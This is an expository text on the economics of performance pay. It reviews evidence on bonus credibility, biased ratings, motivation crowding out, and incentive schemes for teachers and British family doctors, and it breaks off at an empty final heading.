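Staff have to believe that the manager will pay a bonus when they have earned it. In the model that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy published in 1994, a firm keeps its promise only if breaking it would cost more than paying the bonus. Suppose a firm owes an analyst a bonus of $10,000. If it refuses to pay, she will stop doing the work that only her manager can judge, and the firm will lose the $1,500 a year that this work brings in after the cost of bonuses. At an interest rate of 10%, that loss is equivalent to losing $15,000 today,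 so the firm pays.

A good objective measure can weaken this trust. Suppose the firm could switch to a formula that recovered $900 of the $1,500. Breaking its promise would then cost it only $600 a year, equivalent to $6,000 today, which is less than the $10,000 it would keep. The analyst can work this out, so she will not believe the promise. Discretionary pay is therefore most credible in firms that expect to need their staff's goodwill for a long time and have no good alternative to it. It is less credible in a firm that is short of cash or about to be sold, because that firm has less to lose by breaking its promise.

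Even an honest manager may find it hard to give different ratings, because she has to work every day with anyone she marks down, while the company pays for her generosity. Ratings are therefore often lenient and bunched in the top one or two grades. If ten analysts on $60,000 share a budget for 3% rises and all receive the same grade, each gets $1,800 however well they worked. Mistakes in merit pay are also expensive because a rise is usually permanent. An extra 2% for one excellent year costs $1,200 every year afterwards, or $12,000 over ten years.

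Ratings also become political when staff put effort into impressing the rater, or when managers reward their allies. Some companies respond by limiting how many people can receive each grade. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka tested this in a laboratory (*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*). Workers were about 6–12% more productive when supervisors had to give different grades than when they could rate freely. The benefit was less clear among people who had already worked under free ratings. When workers could easily sabotage each other, forced grades did more harm than good because workers were competing for the high grades.

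Colleagues often know more than the manager about who did the work, so an employer might ask them to monitor each other. According to the Rotterdam School of Management's *Peer Monitoring Backfires When Managers Control Bonuses* (2026), this improves teamwork until managers gain wide discretion over bonuses. One possible reason is that people describe colleagues differently when their comments to the manager can shift bonus money from one colleague to another. An employer could limit how much of the bonus the manager can change, or use colleagues' reports for training rather than pay.

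### When a bonus spoils the conversation

Managers also need honest information from their staff to help them. A bonus can discourage staff from giving it, even when a formula rather than the manager sets the amount. Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2021), in *Talking about Performance or Paying for it?*, found this in 224 stores of the German supermarket chain where sales bonuses had already failed.

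In a three-month experiment in 2017, researchers randomly assigned whole districts of stores to four groups. Store managers in the first group received 5 cents for every euro of profit above 80% of the planned figure. Those in the second met with their district manager every two weeks to explain what they had done to raise profits, what problems had occurred, and what they would do before the next meeting. The third group had both the bonus and the meetings, and the fourth had neither. All four groups received training about profits and information on which products had the highest margins.

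The meetings alone raised profits by about 7%, or nearly €1,400 per store a month. The bonus alone had no detectable effect, although it paid an average of €178 a month. Stores with both the meetings and the bonus did no better than stores with neither.

Notes from the meetings suggest why. Managers with a bonus reported about as many actions and plans as those without one, but far fewer problems. About 60% of them never mentioned a problem in any meeting, compared with 22% of managers without a bonus. Manthei and colleagues suggest that store managers with a bonus at stake prefer to cope alone because asking for help may look like asking for money. When they looked only at stores whose meetings had covered problems, the bonus no longer cancelled the benefit of the meetings. That comparison is weaker than the main one because the managers who raised problems may have differed in other ways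 from those who did not.

The estimates are also imprecise. The bonus alone could plausibly have done anything from lowering profits by about 8% to raising them by about 12%, and the meetings alone could have raised them by anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The researchers had planned to include a second region, but left it out because senior managers there did not support the project and the district managers held fewer meetings. In a companion experiment elsewhere in the chain, a similar bonus raised profits among managers who had not received the training and product information. The bonus may have added nothing here because the training had already drawn everyone's attention to profit.

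Several large companies, including Adobe, Deloitte and Microsoft, have stopped or changed annual ratings tied to rewards and introduced more regular conversations. Manthei and colleagues quote the head of human resources at Lear, a car-parts maker, who said that reviews linked to pay "discourage straight talk, and too easily become politicized". But staff can still have reasons to impress the boss without a bonus. About 5% of the chain's store managers became district managers each year, at nearly twice the salary, and the person who held the meetings also wrote their annual evaluation. The same meetings might achieve less where staff have no such prospect of promotion.

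## Checking whether money will weaken other motives

The profit bonus for German store managers seems to have made them less willing to talk about problems. A more basic worry is that a bonus can make people less willing to do the work itself. Economists call it crowding out when the offer of a reward or penalty weakens a person's other reasons for acting.

The argument is that people have reasons to work besides pay, and that a reward can weaken those reasons so much that they work less than before. This is also supposed to happen in ordinary jobs as well as in psychology laboratories. A manager could accept that rewards weaken other motives and still use bonuses, because in the basic model a bonus reduces effort only if v, the value a worker places on the effort itself, falls by more than b, the rate of pay, rises.

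### Reasons to work besides pay

At a German retail chain studied by Alfitian and colleagues, apprentices with no attendance bonus missed only about 4% of their working days in 2018, including days when they were ill. They could have taken more paid days off by calling in sick, because the law entitles them to up to six weeks of sick pay and the chain asked for a medical certificate only after three days.

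Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, studied 39 people who were paid a flat $18 an hour to promote a mobile-payments company at an American street festival by persuading passers-by to register by text message. The workers could easily have disappeared into the crowd of about 60,000, and the agency that employed them never saw how many people each worker signed up. Those who never received a bonus still averaged between three and four sign-ups in the first hour.

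The apprentices mostly hoped for a permanent job with the chain, and the festival workers may have wanted the agency to hire them again, so neither group was necessarily working out of pride or duty. There is no obvious reason a bonus would weaken motives like these. Crowding out is a danger mainly when people act from enjoyment, conscience or concern for what others think of them.

### Do rewards weaken interest?

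The modern debate began with the psychologist Edward Deci, who in 1971 asked 24 students to solve block puzzles in three sessions. In the second session he paid half of them $1 for each puzzle they solved. During each session he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzles or read a magazine. The paid group spent about 50 seconds less of this time on the puzzles in the last session than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. With twelve people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Deci also ran a test closer to real work, in which eight students wrote headlines for a student newspaper. Huffman and Bognanno point out that it measured the students' speed but not the quality of their headlines.

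Many similar experiments followed, and psychologists disagreed about what they showed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 of them in 1994 and found that rewards did not reduce people's interest in a task overall. Praise increased it. Interest fell only when people expected a material reward just for doing the task, however well they did it.

Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, which leave people with no interest to lose, and had averaged the benefits of praise with the harm done by money. In their analysis, even rewards for performing well reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task, by 0.28 standard deviations. A typical person who had earned such a reward spent less time on the task than about 61% of people who had not. In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine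 Banko accepted that rewards could reduce interest in enjoyable tasks, but found no such harm when the reward depended on how well people did.

So the two sides disagreed about the case that matters most to employers, payment for good work. They also relied heavily on what people did in their free time after the reward had stopped, a situation that someone on a permanent piece rate never faces. In pooled studies of performance while incentives are in place, the effect ranges from almost none to a moderate gain.

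Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks*, reviewed more than 100 of these tests and found two weaknesses. The typical sample was 15 people, and no test reported output, time spent and speed together. These measures can conflict, because someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time seems less interested if judged by time spent but more productive if judged by puzzles solved per minute.

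They then ran their own version with people who had volunteered to taste and rate cookies in return for more cookies. The volunteers did not know they were in a study. In the first of two sessions, some learned that they would receive 75 cents for each cookie they rated. This paid group rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29% faster. At the start of the second session, the paid group learned that the payments had ended. They still rated slightly more cookies than the people who had never been paid, and worked faster.

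But their ratings seemed to become sloppier. In an interview for Madrian's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson attributes this to resentment at losing the money rather than to a loss of interest in cookies. The distinction may not matter much to an employer, since the work gets worse either way, except that resentment might be avoided by saying from the start when a payment will end. A third group of volunteers knew in advance that only the first session was paid, and Esteves-Sorenson reports that pay did not harm their performance.

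### When the loss is larger than the reward

In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published two field studies in which money produced the opposite of the intended result. The first took place at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting their children at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

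One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but after the fine was introduced, they felt that they were paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini proposed another explanation, that parents had not known what the centre might do if they kept coming late, and stopped worrying when they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small. An employer could make the same mistake by introducing a small pay deduction for something that employees had thought might get them fired.

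In the second study, pairs of Israeli teenagers collected donations door to door. The researchers promised some pairs 1% of what they collected and others 10%, and paid it out of their own funds so that the charities lost nothing.

| Commission | Average collected by each pair |
|---|---|
| None | 239 shekels |
| 1% | 154 shekels |
| 10% | 219 shekels |

The small commission reduced collections by about a third compared with paying nothing. The larger one recovered most of that loss, but not all of it. In a related laboratory test using IQ-test questions, students who earned a tiny sum for each correct answer did worse than unpaid students, while those who earned ten times as much did better. The model predicts both results if any payment reduces v and a larger payment adds more b.

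Many economists doubted that these results said much about jobs. Parents do not expect to pay a teacher for waiting, and volunteers do not expect a commission, so money changed the arrangement for them, but employees already work for money. In a 1999 survey of incentives in firms, quoted by Alfitian and colleagues, Canice Prendergast found the idea of crowding out appealing but saw "little conclusive empirical evidence" for it, particularly in workplaces. As late as 2018, Lazear pointed out that most of the evidence came from laboratories.

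### What people infer from an offer

A bonus could weaken other motives even among people who are used to being paid, if they learn something discouraging from the offer. Bénabou and Tirole modeled this in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). In their model, the employer knows more than a new worker about the job, including how unpleasant it is. The worker knows that employers are more likely to offer extra money for tasks that people avoid, and so takes the offer as a sign that the job is unpleasant.

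The same reasoning can apply to what counts as acceptable behaviour. Suppose a new shop worker sometimes wakes up healthy but tempted to stay at home. A free day is worth anything from €0 to €100 to her, with every value equally likely. She would feel guilty about staying away, and we can put a price on that too. If the shop regards a false sick day as a serious breach, her guilt is worth €100. If everyone quietly tolerates it, the figure is €60. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the shop is strict, so she expects guilt worth

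0.75 × €100 + 0.25 × €60 = €90

and stays at home only when a free day is worth more than that, which is on 10% of healthy days.

The shop now offers €5 for each day she attends. She reasons that a shop with an absence problem is nine times as likely to make such an offer as a shop without one. She therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that the shop is strict from 75% to 25%, and her expected guilt falls from €90 to €70. The guilt and the lost bonus now total €75, so she stays at home on 25% of healthy days. A colleague who has worked there for years also puts her own guilt at €90, but she knows the shop too well for the offer to change her estimate.

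| Healthy days spent at home | New worker | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 10% | 10% |
| With a bonus of €5 a day | 25% | 5% |
| After the bonus ends | 30% | 10% |

The shop would have to pay the new worker €20 a day just to restore her original attendance. At €25 a day, she would stay at home on only 5% of healthy days. The shop would then think the scheme had worked, and would discover the damage to her other motives only if it stopped paying.

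In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the employer foresees how workers will interpret a bonus, so it would not offer one that immediately reduced effort. Incentives therefore have a weak positive effect while they last and a negative effect in the long run. A bonus can backfire immediately, as in the example, only if the employer fails to anticipate what workers will infer from it.

### An attendance bonus that increased absence

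The experiment by Alfitian and colleagues is the strongest evidence that money can weaken other motives in an ordinary job. A human-resources manager at a German supermarket chain wanted to reduce absence among apprentices and had heard that another region was paying an attendance bonus. Nobody had checked whether the bonus worked, so the researchers arranged a trial for 2018.

The researchers assigned whole stores to groups at random, so that apprentices who worked together had the same terms. In one group, apprentices earned €60 to spend in the chain's shops each time they completed three months of perfect attendance. In another, they earned an extra day of holiday instead. The months did not have to be consecutive, and the most anyone could earn in the year was €240 or four days. Of the 346 apprentices, who worked in 232 stores, 144 could earn money, 53 time off and 149 neither.

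Before the trial, apprentices missed about 3.2% of their working days. In 2018, when the flu season was severe, absence rose to 4.1% in the group with no bonus. It rose by a further 2.2 percentage points, or about 50%, among those who could earn money. The margin of error is wide, from an increase of about 4% to a doubling. The time-off bonus had no clear effect, but that group was too small to show whether time off is safer than money.

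The money was a weak incentive, because €20 for a perfect month comes to about 90 cents a working day. An apprentice who missed one day also had no more bonus to lose until the next month, and absences under the bonus became longer but not clearly more frequent. This flaw alone cannot explain why absence was higher with the bonus, because an apprentice who had already lost it for the month had the same financial reason to come to work as one who was never offered it.

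The bonus had very different effects depending on experience. First-year apprentices with a bonus missed about twice as many days as first-years without one, and had fewer months of perfect attendance. Among second-years, the number of days missed did not clearly change, and months of perfect attendance may have risen slightly. The signalling model predicts this difference, because newcomers have more to learn about what their employer regards as normal. When the researchers asked apprentices to guess how many days a year their colleagues missed, first-years' guesses were about twice as spread out as those of second-years.

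The chain stopped offering the bonus at the end of 2018. In the first half of 2019, absence among the apprentices who had started the trial as first-years remained about as high as it had been under the bonus. In another theory of crowding out, a bonus makes it harder for conscientious people to show that they come to work out of duty. If that had been the only cause, absence should have fallen once the bonus ended.

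### What the apprentices said

In the survey after the experiment, apprentices who had been able to earn money scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on a combined measure of guilt and obligation. Their average guess about how often people were absent was 14.5 days a year, close to the other apprentices' guess of 13.8. They also did not expect milder punishment or feel less attached to the company. The offer seems to have changed their view of what they ought to do, but not their beliefs about how other people behaved.

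Only 104 apprentices answered, and the researchers designed these questions after seeing that absence had risen. Some of the extra absence may have come from sick apprentices staying at home, as they should when they work in a food shop. In the group with no bonus, 74% agreed completely that they sometimes came to work sick, compared with 54% of those who could earn a monetary bonus.

Every apprentice, including those in the comparison group, received a letter saying that randomly chosen groups would get a bonus. If the letter alone made absence seem more acceptable, the experiment would understate the damage. There is little sign of this, because absence rose about as much in the comparison group as among the region's full-time staff, who were not part of the trial.

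Most earlier studies of attendance bonuses found that they worked, but nearly all had samples of 50 people or fewer, and most dealt with longer-serving staff. The best-known exception, a large experiment with Indian teachers, began with an absence rate of about 35%, so the teachers had little sense of obligation for a bonus to weaken. The German chain had an absence rate of about 3% at the start, and it decided against introducing the bonus.

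### An award that punished the punctual

People can also resent a reward because it seems unfair. *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) examined a company with five industrial laundries in the American Midwest, one of which introduced an attendance award. According to PsyPost's *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* (2016), managers used a plant-wide meeting to praise everyone with perfect attendance for the month, and gave one of them, chosen at random, a $75 gift card.

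Workers who had often been late became more punctual while they could still win the month's award, but went back to their old habits once they had lost their chance. Some used sick days to stay eligible. Workers who had excellent attendance before the award, when punctuality earned them no reward, started coming late more often in months when they were no longer eligible.

The award also harmed work it did not cover. Workers whose attendance had been above average became 8% less efficient at their daily laundry tasks. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce think these workers felt cheated because the company was rewarding others for something they had always done without thanks. Overall, the award reduced the plant's daily productivity by 1.4%, a loss worth far more than a gift card. This was not an experiment, and the managers who chose to introduce the award may have had problems that the other four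 plants did not. The comparison also relies on only one plant with the award.

Senior executives ended the scheme after less than a year. *The dark side of employee awards* (Roberto, 2013) reports that they did so because it rewarded behaviour the company should be able to expect.

### After a generous bonus ends

The attendance schemes offered little money, so they don't show whether a bonus large enough to change behaviour also weakens other motives. Huffman and Bognanno tested this at the street festival by adding $5 per sign-up to the wages of 20 workers for one hour. They announced at the start of the hour that the bonus would not return. The other 19 workers, at the opposite end of the festival, received their usual pay throughout.

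| Average sign-ups per worker | Bonus group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Hour with the bonus | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Hour with lunch break | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fourth hour | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Fifth hour | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The bonus increased sign-ups while it lasted, but after it ended, the bonus group's sign-ups fell well below the other group's. Over the whole afternoon, both groups averaged about 12 sign-ups per worker, although the bonus cost about $34 per worker. The bonus group had started more slowly, so the bonus may still have increased its total.

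Tiredness does not seem to explain the drop. In a survey a few days later, 85% of the bonus group said they had not been tired or that the lunch break had refreshed them, and the results were similar when the rest were excluded. About half said the bonus had made the later work less fun, and a minority said more fun. The drop was largest among workers who scored high on conscientiousness, but the sample was small, so this is only weak evidence.

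The festival result seems to conflict with the cookie test, where output held up after the money stopped, even though both studies surprised people with a payment and then removed it. The tasks may explain the difference, since volunteers who liked cookies still had cookies to eat, while the festival workers faced two more hours of approaching strangers. The festival study had 39 workers in different parts of one street, so chance or a change in the crowd could also account for some of the gap.

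The festival experiment is most relevant to sales contests and other short-lived incentives. A company that runs a contest in March should also count April's sales. The result matters less for a permanent piece rate, which may weaken other motives but doesn't leave people to rely on them alone, because the pay continues.

### Raising motivation without a bonus

If people work partly for reasons of their own, an employer might try to strengthen those reasons. In *Meaning at Work*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025) tested a programme called "Discover Your Purpose" at a multinational consumer goods company. Employees read, wrote short essays and attended a workshop, where they considered what gave their lives meaning and whether their job was connected to it. The company did not tell them what their purpose should be. In terms of the basic model, the aim was to raise v, or equivalently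 to make effort feel less burdensome.

The researchers randomised invitations among 2,976 office staff and followed them for two years. About half of those invited took part. Among everyone invited, the share whose managers rated them below the expected standard fell by 2.6 percentage points, from about 10%. Half of that drop came from weak performers improving and half from others leaving. Annual departures rose by 2.8 points, from 13.2%, as some people apparently concluded that their job meant little to them.

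Financial incentives mostly raise the output of people who already perform well, as they did at the Dutch call centre, so a gain among the weakest performers is unusual. The programme also cost little because the company's own employees ran the workshops. Ashraf and colleagues estimate an annual return of 3.8% if the improvement lasted one year and at least 72% if it lasted two. With outside consultants, the two-year return would drop to 2%.

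The workshop increased departures, but it appeared to improve retention when employees chose whether to attend. This was because the best performers were the most likely to sign up and were also less likely to leave. Without an experiment, a company that wants people to stay might have misjudged the workshop.

The experiment shows that an employer can improve performance without changing the pay scheme, at least among office staff whose jobs give them some room to find meaning. It does not show that purpose can replace performance pay, because everyone kept their existing bonuses, which averaged about 10% of fixed pay, and no group received a larger bonus instead of the workshop. Managers' ratings were also the main measure of performance, and some managers may have known who had attended.

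### Before paying for something people already do

Money is most likely to weaken other motives when an employer offers it for behaviour that most people already regard as part of the job, such as turning up on time, following safety rules or helping a new colleague.

- **How many people already do it?** First-year apprentices without a bonus had perfect attendance in 78% of months. Paying 100 of them €20 for each perfect month would cost about €1,560 a month before it prevented a single absence. Where most people are failing, as with the Indian teachers, there is more to gain and less goodwill to lose.
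- **Why do the others fail to do it?** If they are ill, cannot get childcare or have an impossible rota, a bonus will not help them. If a few are taking advantage, a manager can speak to those few without announcing a reward to everyone.
- **What will a newcomer conclude?** The employer can describe the scheme to some recent recruits and ask how common they think the problem is. If they guess higher than colleagues who have not heard about it, the offer is giving the wrong impression. A trial that includes only long-serving staff will miss this.
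- **How will people who have always done it feel?** At the laundry, the most reliable workers had the most to resent. Thanking them for their past record might soften this, though Gubler, Larkin and Pierce did not test that.
- **Is the payment large enough, and can it continue?** A token sum may weaken a sense of duty without putting much in its place. A larger one may work, but the employer should expect behaviour to be worse than before if it later has to stop paying.

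## Performance pay in schools, hospitals and government

Teachers, doctors and officials often choose their jobs partly for the good they can do, so offering them bonuses may risk more goodwill than it would at a car-glass company. Their results are also harder to measure. A school has to satisfy parents, head teachers and a ministry, who may disagree about how much exams matter. Some of a teacher's best work shows up only years later, in former pupils' earnings. Classes also differ, so a teacher whose pupils have books and breakfast at home may get better results than a more skilful colleague whose pupils don't.

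Most schemes for teachers deal with these problems by paying for test scores, often for the improvement over a year. Scores arrive regularly, and measuring improvement partly accounts for where pupils started. But a teacher can raise scores by drilling pupils on likely questions, which may teach them little else.

### Why the starting point matters

The harm from drilling depends on what it replaces. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) apply the multitask model to teachers and draw on the economist Derek Neal's argument that distortion matters less where people were doing little to begin with.

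Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit to pupils' learning and 1 point to their test scores, while an hour of drilling adds 0.25 units of learning and 2 points. A bonus for higher test scores then leads two teachers to drill their pupils for all five hours of the school day.

| Before the bonus, the teacher | Learning before | Learning after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
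| taught well for five hours | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 10 |
| taught well for one hour and was idle or absent for four | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 10 |

The bonus cuts learning by three-quarters in one class and raises it by a quarter in the other, although both classes end up with the same score.

Much of the teaching time in Indian primary schools went unused. A national survey found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Drilling students for tests may also do less harm in India, because exams dominate schooling there and preparing students for them is close to what good teachers do anyway.

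### Two successes in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested bonuses in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh from 2005 to 2007. In 100 schools, chosen at random, teachers received individual bonuses based on the progress of their own pupils. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 schools had no bonus. In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees (about $11) for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores beyond the first five. An 11-point improvement therefore earned a teacher 3,000 rupees, when a typical salary was 8,000 rupees a month. The researchers set the rate so that bonuses would average around 3% of annual pay.

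After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. The average of the two, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. Teachers taught more, and more effectively, when they were at work, but they did not attend more often. The individual bonus had a larger effect than the shared one (0.28 against 0.15), though the difference was only marginally significant.

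The formula left teachers few easy ways to raise scores without improving learning. Every pupil's progress counted, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on children near a pass mark. A child who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils away. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally the same day. One weakness was that each year's score became the next year's starting point, which could have produced a ratchet effect. But the gain grew from 0.15 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 by the end of the second.

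The researchers also gave 200 other schools either an extra teacher or a grant for materials. Those schools gained less than half as much as the bonus schools, although the bonuses cost about 25% less.

A simpler scheme paid teachers for turning up. *Monitoring Works*, an early account of the experiment, describes 120 single-teacher informal schools in rural India. Teachers in a randomly chosen half received a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a child photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports that these teachers earned 50 rupees for each day they attended after the first ten in a month. Their absence rate was 22%, compared with 42% in the other schools. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports that test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

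Duflo and colleagues concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money, not just to the cameras' monitoring. They modeled teachers' daily choices about whether to come in, using the fact that the pay incentive changed during the month. Near the end of the month, a teacher with little chance of reaching ten days gained nothing by coming in. Teachers in these schools were often absent to begin with, unlike the German apprentices whose attendance bonus backfired.

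### Separating who applies from how they teach

Neither Indian experiment shows whether performance pay would attract worse teachers, such as people who care more about money than about children. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues tested this in Rwanda by randomising twice (*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, 2021). They divided teaching jobs into 18 local labour markets, by district and subject, and randomly chose whether to advertise performance pay or fixed pay in each. Once the recruits had started work, the researchers randomised again among the 164 schools, so some people who had applied for fixed pay received performance pay, and vice versa. A signing bonus ensured that nobody was worse off because of the switch.

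The effort effect is the difference between teachers who had answered the same kind of advertisement but worked under different contracts, and the selection effect is the difference between teachers who had answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract.

The performance contract was a tournament that paid the top fifth of teachers in each district 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of a year's salary. Everyone on the fixed contract received an extra 20,000 francs, so the two contracts cost the same. The ranking combined pupils' learning with the teacher's attendance, lesson planning and classroom practice. To allow for differences between classes, the researchers compared each pupil's progress with that of pupils who had started at a similar level.

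In the second year, the effect of performance pay on teachers' effort raised pupil learning by 0.16 standard deviations. The total gain, including the effect of selection, was 0.20. Teachers on performance pay were present 8 percentage points more often, even though attendance had been close to 90% before the experiment, and observers rated their teaching slightly higher.

Advertising performance pay attracted people who gave away less money in a game designed to measure intrinsic motivation. But these recruits had similar skills to the others and taught at least as well. Teachers on performance pay were also no more likely to quit. Leaver and colleagues caution that a permanent scheme might change who trains as a teacher, an effect that a two-year experiment cannot show.

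### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

Kenyan schools also had high absence, but a prize for exam results produced a much narrower gain there. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer report an experiment in 100 primary schools, half of which could win prizes in 1998 and 1999 for their pupils' results in district exams. Each teacher at a winning school received goods worth between $26 (bed linen) and $51 (a suit), or 21–43% of a month's salary. Schools could win for high scores or for improvement, and 24 of the 50 won a prize.

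By the second year, the score used to award the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. About two-thirds of this difference came from more pupils sitting the exams. Absent pupils were given 15 out of 100 in most subjects and 0 in English, an average of about 13, while pupils who sat the exams averaged 38. Persuading one more pupil to sit the exams therefore raised that pupil's score by about 25 points.

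| Source of the gain | Calculation | Points added to the school average |
|---|---|---|
| More pupils sitting exams | 7% of pupils × 25 points | 1.8 |
| Better results among those who sat them | 59% of pupils × 1.7 points | 1.0 |

The rule was meant to stop teachers from encouraging weak pupils to drop out. The drop-out rate did not change, but getting enrolled pupils to sit an exam does not teach them anything.

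Scores on the district exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect in the second year was close to zero on a separate set of exams that earned no prizes and mostly had no multiple-choice questions. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two effects differed, but the teachers' behaviour is consistent with a difference. They held more exam-preparation sessions, but their attendance did not improve. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they were setting more homework, but pupils reported no difference. The gain in the prize score disappeared the year after the scheme ended.

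### Large bonuses with no effect in American cities

In Nashville, a much larger reward did not even raise the rewarded scores. *Teacher Pay for Performance* (Springer, Ballou and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that recruited 296 middle-school maths teachers and offered about half of them bonuses of $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000 a year. The researchers measured each pupil's progress against the state average for pupils with the same earlier score. Teachers had to match the past performance of the top fifth of the city's maths teachers to earn the smallest bonus, and that of the top 5% to earn the largest. They lost part of the bonus if their pupils fell behind in other subjects.

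Over three years, pupils whose teachers could earn a bonus did no better overall than other pupils. Fifth graders did gain, in a grade where teachers more often taught the same children several subjects, but the gain had disappeared by the end of sixth grade. Half of the teachers left the study before the three years ended, although Springer and colleagues found no sign that this had biased the result.

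The share of eligible teachers who won a bonus rose from 41 of 143 in the first year to 44 of 84 in the third. But maths scores were rising across the city, probably because schools faced federal sanctions for poor results and had grown used to a new test. Many weaker teachers had also left the study. Without a comparison group, a school district could easily have taken the higher share of winners as a sign that the scheme was working.

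The targets were within reach for many teachers. About half of those without bonuses could have reached the lowest one if their pupils had answered two or three more of the roughly 55 test questions correctly. But most participants did not believe the winners were better teachers than the rest, and the bonus hardly changed how teachers taught.

From 2007 to 2010, New York City offered bonuses to more than 200 whole schools. A school could earn $3,000 for each unionised member of staff by reaching its annual target, or $1,500 for getting at least 75% of the way. The city paid out about $75 million. The schools were chosen by lottery, and Fryer found no benefit. In primary schools the effect was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. In middle schools scores fell by 0.05 standard deviations a year in maths and 0.03 in reading.

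Fryer thinks the main problem was complexity. The target depended on a report-card score that combined pupils' progress and results, attendance, and surveys of parents, pupils and teachers, so staff could not easily predict what extra work would earn. Group size may also have mattered. The average New York school had about sixty teachers, and most schools chose to share the money almost equally, whereas schools in Andhra Pradesh averaged three teachers. Turner and Goodman, in *The Design of Teacher Incentive Pay and Educational Outcomes*, found small gains in maths in the New York schools where teachers had the least incentive to free-ride. But smaller teams may not be enough, because another American experiment that paid teams of teachers also failed to raise scores, according to Vanderbilt University's *Team incentives alone do not boost student performance* (2013).

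A meta-analysis of 37 studies puts the average effect of merit pay in the United States at 0.043 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to just below the 52nd. NCTQ, an American group that researches teacher quality, notes that schemes did better when they included training, rewarded individuals and used several measures of performance.

### Dallas pays for better teachers

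More recent American evidence suggests that pay can improve schools by changing who teaches in them. Education Week (2023) quotes Heather Peske, president of the National Council on Teacher Quality, who sees little evidence that bonuses make teachers work harder but says bonuses help districts recruit and keep good teachers.

Dallas went further than most by replacing its whole salary scale. From 2015, a teacher's pay depended on a rating based on about ten classroom observations a year, pupils' progress and, for most classes, a pupil survey. Salaries ran from $45,000 to $90,000. Education Next's *The Power of Performance Pay* reports that by 2019, scores had risen by 0.16 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading, compared with similar schools elsewhere in Texas. Changes in the teaching staff accounted for more than half of the gain. Teachers who left had much lower ratings than those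 who stayed.

In 2016 the district began offering highly rated teachers an extra $6,000 to $10,000 a year to work in its worst-performing schools. Existing staff had to reapply, and the district replaced about 80% of the teachers and every principal. *Attracting and Retaining Highly Effective Educators in Hard-to-Staff Schools* (Morgan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that these schools almost caught up with the district average. *Teacher pay and student achievement* (Smith, 2026) puts the immediate gains above 0.4 standard deviations in maths and above 0.3 in reading. In sixth grade, children who had spent three years in the programme were still well ahead of similar pupils, so the gains reflected more than preparation for one year's test.

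The programme ended at several of the schools in 2019 because they had improved so much. More than 40% of their competent teachers (those rated "proficient I" or higher) then left, and scores fell by 0.23 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in reading.

This was not a randomised experiment, and the schools also offered three meals a day, after-school activities and more teaching time, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the stipends. The district as a whole probably gained less than these schools, because the teachers who moved to them had left pupils at other schools.

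### Paying British doctors by the point

Health services can often pay for particular actions, such as taking a patient's blood pressure, rather than for patients' recovery. Britain did this on a large scale in 2004 with the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which offered general practices (local family doctors' surgeries) up to 1,050 points for meeting 146 indicators. The scheme could provide about a quarter of a practice's income.

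One indicator was worth up to 56 points for keeping the blood pressure of patients with hypertension at or below 150/90. A practice began to earn points when 25% of these patients met the standard and earned all 56 at 70%. At roughly £75 a point in the first year, each additional 1% of patients between those thresholds earned an average practice about £93, and any above 70% earned it nothing more. Doctors could exclude patients for whom a treatment was unsuitable, so that they did not lose money by caring for difficult cases.

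Practices earned 91% of the points in the first year, although the government had budgeted for about 75%. Care had been improving before 2004, so some of the money rewarded what doctors would have done anyway.

*Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, 2009) covers 42 practices. When the payments began, improvement in care sped up for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three. Unrewarded care for asthma and heart disease got worse between 2005 and 2007, and patients had become less likely to see their usual doctor. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in 148 practices. Rewarded activities improved quickly and then levelled off, while unrewarded ones fell below the level projected from earlier trends.

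It is less clear whether patients lived longer. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016) compared Britain with other rich countries and found no statistically significant reduction in deaths from the conditions the scheme covered.

### When the payments stopped

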